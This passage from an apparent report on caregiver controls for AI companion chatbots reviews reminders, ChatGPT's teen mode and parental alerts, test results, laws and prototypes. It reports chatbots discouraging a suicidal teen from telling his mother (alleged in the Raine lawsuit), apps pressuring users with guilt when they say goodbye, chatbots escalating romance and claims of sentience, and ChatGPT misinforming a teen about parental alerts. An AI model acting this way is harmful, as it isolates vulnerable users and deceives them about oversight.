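The experiment can't show what a reminder does, either. The neutral chat contained one sentence about lacking feelings but also changed the whole tone, and either could have lowered the closeness. Reminders matter because some laws now require them, and researchers disagree about whether they help. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper, which argues that such rules could worsen distress in people who are already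 isolated. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the paper's two authors want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording is best. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that another research team thinks reminders in the chat could help.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person could plausibly backfire. *What Parents Can See* cites a study in which teenagers expected chatbots to be good listeners because they have no emotions, and to keep secrets because they are outside the human social world. Telling such a teenager "I'm not a person" repeats her reason for confiding in the chatbot. But the same words might have stopped Thongbue Wongbandue if the chatbot had said them in answer to his question.

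No trial of these reminders, or of prompts to take a break, appears to exist. The closest study is *Safety Nudges* (2026), which put warnings about risks into the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude for about a week. The participants were paid American adults, and changes from one week to the next might have come from what they were doing at the time or from knowing that the study was about chatbot risks. The study also didn't establish whether people's later behavior changed. A useful trial would give reminders to some users and not others, then compare the two groups after a few months on sleep, time with friends and how much they had told the chatbot.

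Chatbots pose a difficulty for caregivers' comments that television did not, because a chatbot keeps talking after the caregiver has stopped. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of people with delusional beliefs about a chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These were extreme cases, and ordinary users may see much less of this. But if a father explains on Sunday that a character's affection is generated text, the character may still declare its love every night that week.

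*What Parents Can See* cites a survey in which only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months.

### Secrecy, and the Raine case

Chatbot use is easy to hide. UMass Chan Medical School cites a study in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who had used a chatbot for mental health advice hadn't told anyone. Television offers no real parallel, because a child might hide what he watches but can't confide in a program instead of a parent.

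A chatbot might also encourage the secrecy. Matthew and Maria Raine alleged this in a lawsuit they filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family. It says that when he wrote of wanting to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. ChatGPT also allegedly told him it was wise not to open up to his mother for the time being.

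OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer, filed that November, it said the full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he violated its terms by getting around its safeguards.

Both the allegation and the reply could be true. A system could recommend a hotline a hundred times and still, on one night, discourage a boy from talking to his mother. If it did, it interfered with disclosure, the best-supported way for parents to learn what is going on. In that case, a parent also couldn't safely wait to hear about trouble just because their child has always told them things before.

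Reading the chat logs lets parents see what a child doesn't tell them, but it takes time and training. Some of the Character.AI conversations that Yu and colleagues collected took up to 40 minutes to read, so the researchers showed parents and experts only excerpts. Even a parent who reads every line can miss growing reliance, because it becomes apparent only over weeks.

### A medium that answers back

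Parents in the Seattle program could choose shows by their ratings because an episode is the same every time, but no one can preview a chat with an AI before it happens. Parents and experts in the study by Yu and colleagues suggested film-style ratings and cards listing a character's age, values and likely behavior. These could help a parent avoid the worst characters, but a rating describes a character at the start of a chat, and a mild character can behave differently after an hour of following the user's lead.

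AI replies also adapt to the person. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, suggests that personalisation, instant answers and endless conversation could make AI harder to put down than older media. Memory may make it harder still. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely too much on AI companions, says closely tailored replies and a stable personality can strengthen attachment. It recommends letting users delete memories and leave without guilt.

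Television limits had to overcome a child's wish to see the next show, but limits on companion apps may have to overcome the app's attempts to keep her from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered a user's goodbye with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints at what the user would miss. These replies kept people chatting longer. A child who says goodbye at a ten o'clock limit may be told how lonely the character will be.

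The same responsiveness can help caregivers. Because the software writes a new reply each time, it can refuse a sexual scene, explain that it has no feelings, suggest a hotline or notify a parent, even late at night in a conversation nobody will read. But how well it does these things depends on the company, whose interest in keeping users talking may conflict with the caregiver's interest in getting them to go to bed.

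The table brings these differences to bear on the main findings from older media and adult care.

| Earlier finding | How well it carries over to companion AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly television budget slightly reduced aggression in 9-year-olds. | Partly | Adults who stopped using AI became slightly less lonely, but no trial has tested a daily cap or included children. |
| Families found that a night-time curfew on social media improved sleep. | Well | A person who is awake at one in the morning loses sleep whatever is on the screen. |
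| Better programs improved small children's behavior. | Poorly for open chat, better for fixed stories | A parent can't check a conversation in advance. |
| A comment about the victim kept boys from becoming more aggressive after a cartoon. | Uncertain | The chatbot replies again after the parent has gone, and people can know it's software and still get attached. |
| Children took a parent's company as approval of the program. | Probably well | They are judging the parent, who behaves much the same beside any screen. |
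| Disclosure predicted less delinquency, and parents' questions didn't. | Mostly | Logs now reveal what only the child could once tell, but the chatbot also gives her somewhere else to confide. |
| Families in trouble supervise more, which distorts surveys. | Well | Worried parents will presumably check chat logs for the same reason they check phones. |
| Fraud warnings faded within six months unless repeated. | Well, and they may fade faster | A companion talks to the person far more often than a caregiver repeats the warning. |
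| Most alerts about rare dangers are false. | Well | The arithmetic is the same, though the error rates will differ. |

### Four people, five kinds of supervision

The differences matter more for some people than for others. The four below are invented.

An 8-year-old talks to the voice assistant on the kitchen counter, mostly about sharks, and has begun telling it good night. Older research fits her best. Her mother can keep the speaker in the kitchen, and limits seem to help most at about this age. Her mother can't preview the answers but can hear them, so using the speaker together takes almost no effort. When it gives an odd answer, her mother should say so, because silence might look like agreement. *What Parents Can See* cites research in which middle schoolers believed that chatbots are always right, and a younger child is unlikely to be more sceptical, so looking up one of the speaker's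 shark facts in a book is a good way to talk about its answers. Her mother can read the history openly if she likes, but an alert adds little when a parent is in the next room.

A 15-year-old vents to a chatbot every night about school and her friends. Restricting her use is risky because she could lose the one place where she says these things. The trial with first-year students suggests that the chatbot may improve her mood for the evening without making her less lonely. A curfew still makes sense to protect her sleep, and so does an earlier one on nights when a friend or an aunt is free to talk. Using the chatbot together would hardly work, since she is unlikely to vent freely in front of a parent. Her parents would learn more from a monthly summary than from the chat log, and an alert would reach them only in a crisis.

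Talking to their teenager is probably parents' best option. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, whom Chatterjee interviewed, would watch for whether a teenager goes to the chatbot instead of a friend, a therapist or a responsible adult. Parents could ask about this directly, and ask what the chatbot does better than they do. The answer may reflect badly on them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the children who liked the affectionate chatbot got along less well with their families, so improving family relationships may do more than any phone setting.

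A man of 74 calls a character on his tablet his girlfriend. He can make his own decisions, and his son has no authority to limit anything. He knows that she is software, so reminding him would tell him nothing new. The adult trials apply to him more directly than to the 15-year-old, though none focused on older people. They suggest that daily personal chats may leave him a little lonelier, which his son could mention once, along with an invitation to lunch. According to the UBC page on chatbot addiction, real relationships did the most to reduce dependence among people who had become emotionally attached. The father may respond better if his son asks to meet the girlfriend than if he asks to read the messages. Meeting her would also let the son notice if the conversation turned to money, which the trusted contact in ChatGPT wouldn't tell him about. The son should worry most if his father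 stops saying that she is software.

An 82-year-old woman with moderate dementia chats to a character on a care home's tablet. Explaining things to her helps least, since she may forget the explanation by the afternoon. Limits can help if they follow a lawful decision made in her interests, but they should be set on the tablet so that she doesn't have to remember them. Restricting the character to telling stories, so that it can't suggest a meeting, removes the risk that led to Wongbandue's death and still gives her company. A carer who sits with her can notice when she becomes upset and close the app. If nobody can sit with her, staff should look through the chats every few days, with her agreement each time if she can give it. An alert about suicide would miss the most important message in her case, one containing an address.

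## The controls now offered and how they performed in tests

OpenAI's controls for ChatGPT affect more families than any other company's. Most children who talk to a chatbot talk to a general assistant, and in the Common Sense Media survey, 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT, far more than named any other chatbot. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025 and launched a mode for teenagers on 18 August 2026.

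### What a parent can change in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are automatically put into the teen mode, which isn't a separate app, if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The mode restricts sexual, violent and other sensitive content, suggests breaks, and should avoid romantic language and any hint that the chatbot has feelings. It applies even if no parent is involved, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants it to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls".

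The parental controls are additional settings for families with linked accounts. The table lists the settings described in OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as of the end of November 2026, along with the company's feature for adults.

| Kind of control | What ChatGPT offers | Default | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Quiet hours block ChatGPT between set times | Off | No daily allowance of minutes |
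| Content | A filter reduces graphic content, sexual or violent role-play, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals | On | A parent may be able to turn it off, but the teenager can't |
| Summaries | None | None | Parents can't see chats, chat history or current activity |
| Alerts | Serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, account closures over violence | On after linking | Can take a few hours to start working |
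| Age assignment | Stated age, or an estimate from how the person uses the account | Automatic | Depends on the estimate if the user lies |
| Adults | Trusted Contact, whom the user chooses | Off | Covers only talk of suicide |

If the father of the 14-year-old links the accounts and changes nothing else, he gets alerts and the content filter but no help with her staying up until 1 a.m. He has to set the quiet hours himself. He may also want to turn off the setting that lets OpenAI use her conversations to improve its models, which is on by default. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so a long chat that she returns to every night may keep its old settings.

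Without summaries, he also can't see whether she is coming to rely on ChatGPT. OpenAI has a good reason to keep transcripts private, but a count of the nights she used it late wouldn't reveal what she wrote.

OpenAI is also adding alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a threat of violence, though not every family has them yet. The alerts about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not Work, a mode that can browse websites and run code.

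ChatGPT's parental controls end when OpenAI identifies the user as 18, and both the parent and the user get a notice. The cutoff depends on age alone and can't take account of capacity. Parents who have used quiet hours for years for a son with a learning disability would lose the settings and alerts together on his 18th birthday, even though he may understand online risks no better than he did the day before. They may be able to invite him to link again, but he would have to accept.

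### Gemini, Meta AI, Character.AI and Alexa

Google's parental-control app, Family Link, lets parents switch off the Gemini chatbot for children under 13. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists the under-13 version of Gemini as "High Risk". In a separate test in November 2025, Common Sense Media tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenagers' accounts, turning on protections where the companies offered them. It found failures across mental health conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

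Meta says its supervision tools let parents limit a teenager to as little as 15 minutes a day, block set hours, and see whom the teenager messages. Those tools were built around social media. Meta had also announced controls that would show parents how their teenagers interact with its AI products, but its January 2026 list of what parents could already do didn't include them.

In 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that tells parents how much time their teenager spends on the app and which characters she talks to most, but doesn't include the conversations. ChatGPT lacks a similar summary. Since Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, there has been much less to report.

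Amazon lets parents set time limits and content filters for a child's use of its voice assistant, Alexa, and the account holder can review what people have asked the speaker. These controls suit an 8-year-old asking about sharks. They are more awkward with an older adult, because a son who sets up his mother's speaker on his own account can read her requests even if she doesn't know it. Amazon sold Alexa Together, a service for relatives of older people, until 2024.

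### The October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (7 October 2026) rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings. Common Sense Media asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts and kinds of accounts before and after the launch so they could compare ChatGPT's answers. They set the age on most accounts to between 13 and 17, and on some to 19.

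ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. It had also done so before the launch, so the refusals can't be attributed to the teen mode. But testers could get it to play a partner by asking questions that assumed a relationship, such as "Are you cheating on me?" It also declined to act out violent scenes but then acted them out in the next sentence.

The friendliness that the new mode was meant to reduce hardly changed. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same answer it had given in the earlier round.

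### Alerts that didn't arrive

To test the alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. They talked for fixed lengths of time, from under five minutes to an hour, and disclosed the danger explicitly within the first few exchanges. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

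Alerts came only from accounts that testers had been using for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one of these accounts, and child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. That account produced two alerts, one three hours and one three days after the first such prompt. After the launch, another account produced two alerts from 450 prompts, each within an hour of testers raising the topic.

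That second result is not as bad as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes it sound. Of the 450 prompts, 199 called for no crisis resource, and a parent needs only one message about self-harm. The three-day delay is more worrying. When Common Sense Media made similar disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent got a phone call within 15 minutes.

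OpenAI's main reply is that much of the alert testing ended before the accounts had finished linking. A representative told Tech Times UK that the company first checks a parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and that this can take several hours. The check is a sensible precaution, since a dangerous adult could misuse a link to a child's account. The delay happens only once, when the accounts are linked, and after that OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour.

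Common Sense Media accepts that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours required. Others had been linked for longer and also produced no alerts. It hasn't published how many of these there were, which is the number that would help most in interpreting the result. If there were five, the system caught 60% of crises this explicit, and each account were an independent trial, all five would produce no alert only about 1% of the time. With two accounts, that would happen 16% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that the system catches fewer than 60%.

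The reply also doesn't explain the alerts that took three hours and three days, since the account that produced them had been in use for weeks.

Common Sense Media suspects that alerts depend more on a history of alarming messages than on the severity of any one message. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year would be no better protected than a new user the first time she sends an alarming message. But the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the others were free, and testers had used the paid accounts to send far more messages that could have triggered an alert. Testers could narrow this down by linking some new accounts, waiting two days, using half of them for homework, and then sending the same explicit message from all of them.

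OpenAI announced alerts about disordered eating on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September. This also complicates the test results, because half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders. At least some of the testing probably took place after the alerts were live, since a screenshot that appears to come from it is dated 17 September. But for 23 days, parents who had read the announcement could reasonably have believed the alerts were already on.

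One screenshot shows ChatGPT telling a teenager on a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents. That would be a serious fault even if every alert worked. A teenager can't fairly agree to supervision if the software misinforms her about it, and if she believed the chatbot, she would probably feel betrayed when a parent responded to an alert.

### Crisis referrals

The assessment's other main test was whether ChatGPT referred the teenager herself to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and judged that 201 warranted a referral. Testers then checked whether ChatGPT named a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource.

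| What the response included | Before the teen mode | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed about 52 of the 201 warranted referrals (26%) after the launch, compared with about 46 before, so the teen mode changed little on this measure. The number of prompts answered with a hotline fell more, by about 20, and most of that drop came from a few topics. On depression, the share of answers with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, and about one answer in eight on that topic gave no resource, both before and after the launch.

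ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult in 94% of cases, so she usually still got some guidance when it missed a referral. This may be the most valuable number in the table for caregivers, because it shows how often the chatbot encouraged disclosure. But the message has to be clear. After the launch, the answers contained fewer urgent phrases such as "right now", and their average reading level on matched prompts rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. Experts still judged much of the advice clinically sound.

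ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of them needed one. A child who often gets unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

OpenAI replied to Axios that its own larger-scale data shows ChatGPT displaying hotline resources to under-18s more often during the test period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). OpenAI's claim and the test results could both be true. More teenagers might have been writing about suicide in September, when school was back, or OpenAI might count a banner that the testers didn't. A rise in hotlines shown also doesn't measure how many teenagers should have seen one and didn't.

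### Time limits and false ages

With quiet hours on, ChatGPT shut down at the set time, and the teenager could get past the block only by changing the time zone on her device.

Study Hours are much weaker. A parent can choose times when new chats open in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. ChatGPT does this by putting "@study" at the start of the teenager's message, but the teenager can delete it. When testers did, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility is deliberate and follows advice from education experts and teenagers. The design is reasonable for a 17-year-old, but the mother of a 13-year-old could reasonably assume that her child can't turn the tutoring mode off.

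Break reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw only two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

OpenAI's first report on teenage use, also published on 7 October, gives a more favorable picture. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of nearly half of the reminders. The company takes this as a sign that its measures are working, but some of those chats would have ended without a reminder. If chats had ten minutes left on average when the reminder appeared, and ended at random moments, 39% would end within five minutes even without it. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group.

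The same report put average use at under 15 minutes a day, and Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) adds that fewer than 2% of teenagers talk to it for over three hours straight. Caregivers can learn little from an average like this about the children they worry about most, and 2% could still mean up to 20,000 of every million teenage users.

The testers also registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as children would. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about locker combinations, middle-school homework and wanting a driver's license. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged this in its answers, but OpenAI did not move the accounts to the teen mode during the test. The company told Fried that its system relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that it adds some weaker protections in the meantime.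 The seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have moved. Two weeks is still a long time to leave a self-declared 13-year-old in the adult version, and a parent who sees the chatbot address a child as a 13-year-old may wrongly assume that the teen protections are on.

### What a scripted test can show

Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments* describes the method as simulating how young people really use AI. Such a test can prove that a control fails in a given situation. If a tester can turn off the tutoring mode by deleting one word, so can a teenager. Running the same prompts before and after a launch can also reveal changes that don't show up in a company's averages, such as hotlines nearly disappearing from answers about depression.

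The test can't show how often the controls fail for real families. The 26% is a share of prompts that psychiatrists and testers compiled, and real teenagers may hint more, joke more, or write in another language. The testers used only accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the assessment didn't measure how closely the scorers agreed. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the differences may not be due to the teen mode.

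Scripts built around true crises also can't measure false alarms. A system that alerted parents to everything would have passed the alert test, though most of its alerts in ordinary use would be false. A fuller test would include invented teenagers who write horror stories or history essays, and would count how often the system alerted their parents. Even that test couldn't show whether an alert helps, because there would be no real child for a parent to respond to.

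TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes an earlier test by another group, the Family Online Safety Institute, that found similar weak points. In November 2025, the institute used a simulated teenager's account and found problems with age checks, delayed enforcement and risky content. It tested the older controls, so its results can't show how the current ones perform.

The institute that ran the October tests gets money from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of products it rates. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) confirms that OpenAI is one of the funders. This would be more troubling if the rating had been favorable. Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group, which could push it toward harsher ratings, and it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. Anyone with two accounts can repeat the Study Hours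 test in an afternoon, which is the best protection against either bias.

### Families who never link

OpenAI hasn't said how many families have linked their accounts. Common Sense Media expects the number to be low because, in its experience with social media, most families don't understand parental controls or don't adopt them.

Low uptake would matter more than most of the faults testers found. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that alerts bring a helpful parent to 66 of every 100 crises on linked accounts. If one family in ten links accounts, alerts would bring a helpful parent to about 7 of every 100 crises among all teenagers. Persuading another tenth of families to link accounts would help far more than improving the classifier.

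The families who link accounts probably aren't typical either. The teenager has to agree, and one who tells her parents most things is more likely to accept than one who is hiding a companion character. If so, the controls are most common in homes where parents would have heard about problems anyway.

A child can also get around the controls without unlinking her account. Consumer Reports notes that she can open a new account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. Unlinking sends her father a notice, but opening a second account doesn't. The first account stays linked and keeps its quiet hours, but it produces no alerts because she no longer uses it. Her father can't see her activity, so he can't tell whether she has stopped using the account or is using it without problems. The same is true if she switches to a different app.

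### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the best-known American law on companion chatbots. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI where a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a protocol for talk of suicide. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is AI, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made the year before.

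The law as signed doesn't give parents any settings, summaries or alerts. It also depends on the company knowing the child's age, which was the problem with the accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Ordinary voice-controlled speakers are exempt if they don't sustain a relationship with the user, so the law wouldn't cover most of what the 8-year-old does in the kitchen.

According to Common Sense Media, a newer California law will require companies to switch off advertising settings for teenagers in the state, and teenagers won't be able to turn them back on alone, even after unlinking from a parent. Federal law gives parents a direct say mainly over the personal data of children under 13, which online services generally can't collect without a parent's consent. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media found that the sign-up process doesn't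 check for it.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine unless that is obvious. The ban could in principle protect the widow or the man with dementia as well as a child, but it gives their caregivers no controls. Under EU data-protection law, a service that relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16 must get that consent from a parent, though countries can lower the age to 13.

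Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, was aimed at search engines and at services where users see each other's posts. A chatbot that talks only to its own user could fall outside it, and in February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules can force a company to deal with illegal material, but they don't give parents information about a child's use, such as how late the child was talking to a chatbot character.

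The most detailed requirements for caregiver controls are in a proposed settlement that Meta and 52 attorneys general announced on 26 August 2026. It is worth up to $18 billion and concerns claims that Meta misled the public about the risks of Instagram and Facebook to children. *An Update on the Harms of Social Media on Teen Mental Health* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the terms. Teenagers in the participating states would get a two-hour daily limit across both apps, including any extra accounts, and only a parent could lift it. Posting and the main feeds would be off from midnight to 6 a.m. by default. Parents who use the supervision tools would get updates on their teenager's use, and notices when the teenager adds a second account or tries to change a protective setting.

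Most of the terms would last ten years, and an independent auditor would report to the attorneys general for the first five. When Kuntz described the agreement two days later, it still needed a judge's approval. About $5.3 billion of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and payments.

The time limits would apply even in families that never open a settings page. The notice about a second account would reveal something the father of the 14-year-old can't see in ChatGPT. But the published terms cover Instagram and Facebook and don't mention Meta AI. The terms for the night block list the feeds, stories and short videos but not private messages, where Thongbue Wongbandue met Big sis Billie on Facebook.

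TechRepublic reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including protections that involve AI chatbots. The order applies only to Meta, so it doesn't protect teenagers who use AI characters on other companies' apps.

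## Controls that would support effective supervision

The findings from older media, adult care and the tests of ChatGPT point to seven requirements a regulator could set to improve caregiver controls at every company, not only Meta. Some of the seven have much firmer support than others.

| Requirement | Reason | Cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that start at a time set in advance, in place of cut-offs in mid-chat | Families found a curfew fairer and easier to enforce than a 15-minute limit. | A cut-off can close a chat on someone in distress. | Fairly high for sleep, low for other harms |
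| Summaries of hours, time of night and signs of reliance, which both sides can see | Reliance shows over weeks, and a parent skimming one night's log will miss it. | A summary can miss a single dangerous line. | Moderate for noticing reliance, low for reducing it |
| Prompts that help a family talk | Parents who ask more get told more, and disclosure predicts less trouble. | Families may come to ignore them as nagging. | Low to moderate |
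| A shared session mode | A parent learns how the child interprets a character, which no log shows. | It takes time, and the child may read it as approval. | Low |
| Alerts with published error rates | Most alerts about rare dangers can be false. | Someone has to follow up alerts, and poor figures may put families off. | High for publishing, low for alerts reducing harm |
| Settings that loosen with age | Strict rules seem to help before about 13 and less afterwards. | Some 17-year-olds need more protection than some 14-year-olds. | Low to moderate |
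| For adults, a contact they choose and can remove | An adult with capacity has to consent to supervision. | A scammer can coach someone to remove the contact. | High as a matter of rights, unknown for harm |

How the app handles a cut-off affects whether it feels like an interruption. The app could tell the 14-year-old at 9:40 that the chat ends at ten, and the character could bring its scene to a close. Five of the six companion apps in the audit sometimes responded to a goodbye with emotional pressure instead. If she writes at 9:59 that she wants to die, the app should keep a crisis chat open past ten and offer a hotline.

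A father's summary of his daughter's chats might read, "Five chats after midnight this week, up from two, mostly about feeling lonely." She would see the same summary and could add a note if the software had misread an English assignment as a sign of despair.

Gupta and colleagues, who had mothers and teenagers explore Character.AI together, argue against automated summaries. They would let teenagers pick which exchanges to show, or let parent and teenager talk to the same character separately and compare what they noticed. Both ideas suit the trusting families in their study, but a teenager who is hiding a character from a parent won't pick the exchange the parent most needs to see. So an automated summary should still report how long and when the teenager chats, and the teenager can choose which conversations to share.

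### What parents ask for

Parents' own wishes differ from this list in some ways. Many parents have never seen their child's chats, so they can't easily say what they would change. John Driscoll and colleagues addressed this in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* by showing parents made-up chats.

The researchers set up three language-model agents. The first received an invented child's age band and gender and wrote something that child might type. The second wrote the chatbot's reply, and the third rejected near-copies. The agents produced 160 scenarios, which the researchers cut to 66 by hand. Four parents then rated each one for realism and for how much it would worry them. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that the parents disagreed about. In one, a child asks how to open a door without a key, and the chatbot refuses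 to help. In another, a child types "I love you" and gets a warm reply.

The team then interviewed 24 other parents of children aged 6 to 18 for 45 minutes each and counted how many asked for each kind of change.

| What parents wanted | Parents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| **In the chatbot's replies** | |
| Correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining the risk | 19 |
| Ask what the child means and respond to the feelings behind it | 17 |
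| Send the child to a parent or another source of help | 16 |
| Refuse, or leave out harmful parts | 14 |
| Use language and ideas that fit the child's age | 9 |
| **In what the parent sees** | |
| Alerts about worrying chats | 20 |
| Full transcripts | 13 |
| Summaries | 8 |

A plain refusal satisfied few parents. One thought the chatbot seemed "broken" when it refused a child's question about a door without asking why the child wanted to know, since a child locked out of the house might ask the same thing. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often.

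These wishes are useful for deciding what to build and test, but they aren't evidence that any of it would help. None of the parents used a control, and the study included no children. Driscoll and colleagues showed the parents a potentially worrying chat and then asked whether they would want to know about it, which is a leading question. The researchers acknowledge that the examples may have steered the answers.

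The study's scenarios would have excluded any chat that alarmed all four raters, because the raters would have disagreed little about it. The 20 parents who wanted alerts were therefore mostly reacting to borderline material, such as a child asking for a mean joke to use at school. Alerts at that threshold would arrive constantly. Each scenario was also a single question and answer, so the parents never saw reliance build up over a month, which may be why so few asked for summaries.

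Some of the features parents wished for could backfire. If a chatbot gently asks a child what she is struggling with, she may confide in it more and in her mother less. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, children felt closer to an affectionate chatbot than to a neutral one. The parents who wanted empathy may be right, but a company should test it together with referring the child to a person, which 16 of them also wanted.

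Driscoll and colleagues make their best proposal in their discussion; it did not come from the parents. Children would have privacy by default, and a parent who wanted to see more would have to state a purpose and a time limit. For example, after a message about self-harm, a father could open his daughter's full chats for two weeks. She would know why, and his access would end automatically.

### Prototypes that people have used

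A few research teams have built working controls and tested them with users, though for phone security rather than chatbots. One is CO-oPS, an app that shows members of a group which apps the others have installed and what data those apps can reach. Parents' apps are visible too. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) describes a laboratory test with 19 pairs of parents and teenagers. Both sides liked looking at each other's apps because it got them talking. But the parents were uneasy about giving up control, and the teenagers felt it wasn't their place to oversee their parents.

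Akter, Alghamdi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Community Oversight for Managing Mobile Privacy and Security*, gave the CO-oPS app to 101 people in 22 groups of relatives, friends or co-workers for four weeks. Participants came to trust one another's decisions more and became more aware of one another's settings. The study had no comparison group. The app also set weekly tasks, such as checking someone else's phone for unsafe apps, so the study doesn't show that people would do this unprompted. Another 29 people quit after the first week. Only six of the 101 were teenagers, and two were 65 or over.

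In *Examining Caregiving Roles to Differentiate the Effects of Using a Mobile App*, Akter, Kropczynski and colleagues (2024) compared the people in the same groups whom others went to for advice with the people who received it. Those who received advice gained more confidence in managing their own phones. They also hid more of their apps from the group, which the helpers thought defeated the purpose. Hiding apps wasn't deceptive, since CO-oPS had invited everyone to choose what to hide during setup. A chatbot company could offer the same feature but tell the caregiver that something is hidden, without revealing what it is, so that the caregiver can ask about it.

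For adults, the closest model for a chosen contact is AppMoD. Wan, Bao and colleagues (2019) tested it in Singapore on people over 50, each paired with a younger relative or friend. The phone showed simulated warnings, for instance that a clock app was sending out the phone's location. Some described real threats and others normal behavior. The older person could decide alone or ask the younger one for advice, which they could then reject.

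The first time they saw a warning, people who asked for advice responded correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for people who decided alone. Including repeat warnings, the figures were 69.4% and 62.7%. The researchers didn't randomise who asked, so people may have asked about different warnings from the ones they handled alone. When 16 of the 18 pairs came back for new warnings, they did no better than before. So the contact may help with the immediate decision, but the older person doesn't seem to learn from it and needs the contact again next time.

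Couples facing memory loss want less one-sided supervision. In *Realizing Choice*, McDonald, Larsen and colleagues (2020) observed couples in which one or both partners had memory concerns as they chose among online safety settings. The couples wanted to monitor shared money together but leave each other free in their social lives, and they expected to change the settings as memory got worse. In *Building for 'We'*, McDonald and Mentis (2021) found that couples didn't want either partner singled out for oversight, and that they would accept closer monitoring if they controlled what triggered it.

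A companion character is part of someone's social life and can also cost money, so the couples' preferences suggest sharing the payments and keeping the chats private. Susan and her mother settled on this arrangement.

In *Negotiating Choice in Online Safeguards for Older Couples with Memory Concerns*, Khoo, McDonald and Mentis (2025) gave older couples with memory concerns a trial version of flexible safeguard settings. The partners worked together but didn't take equal turns, and their choices followed habits that long predated the memory problems. Khoo and colleagues conclude that software should help couples explore and negotiate without requiring a balanced discussion and explicit agreement. That makes sense for couples who have always made decisions together informally, but it is riskier if one partner has always made the decisions.

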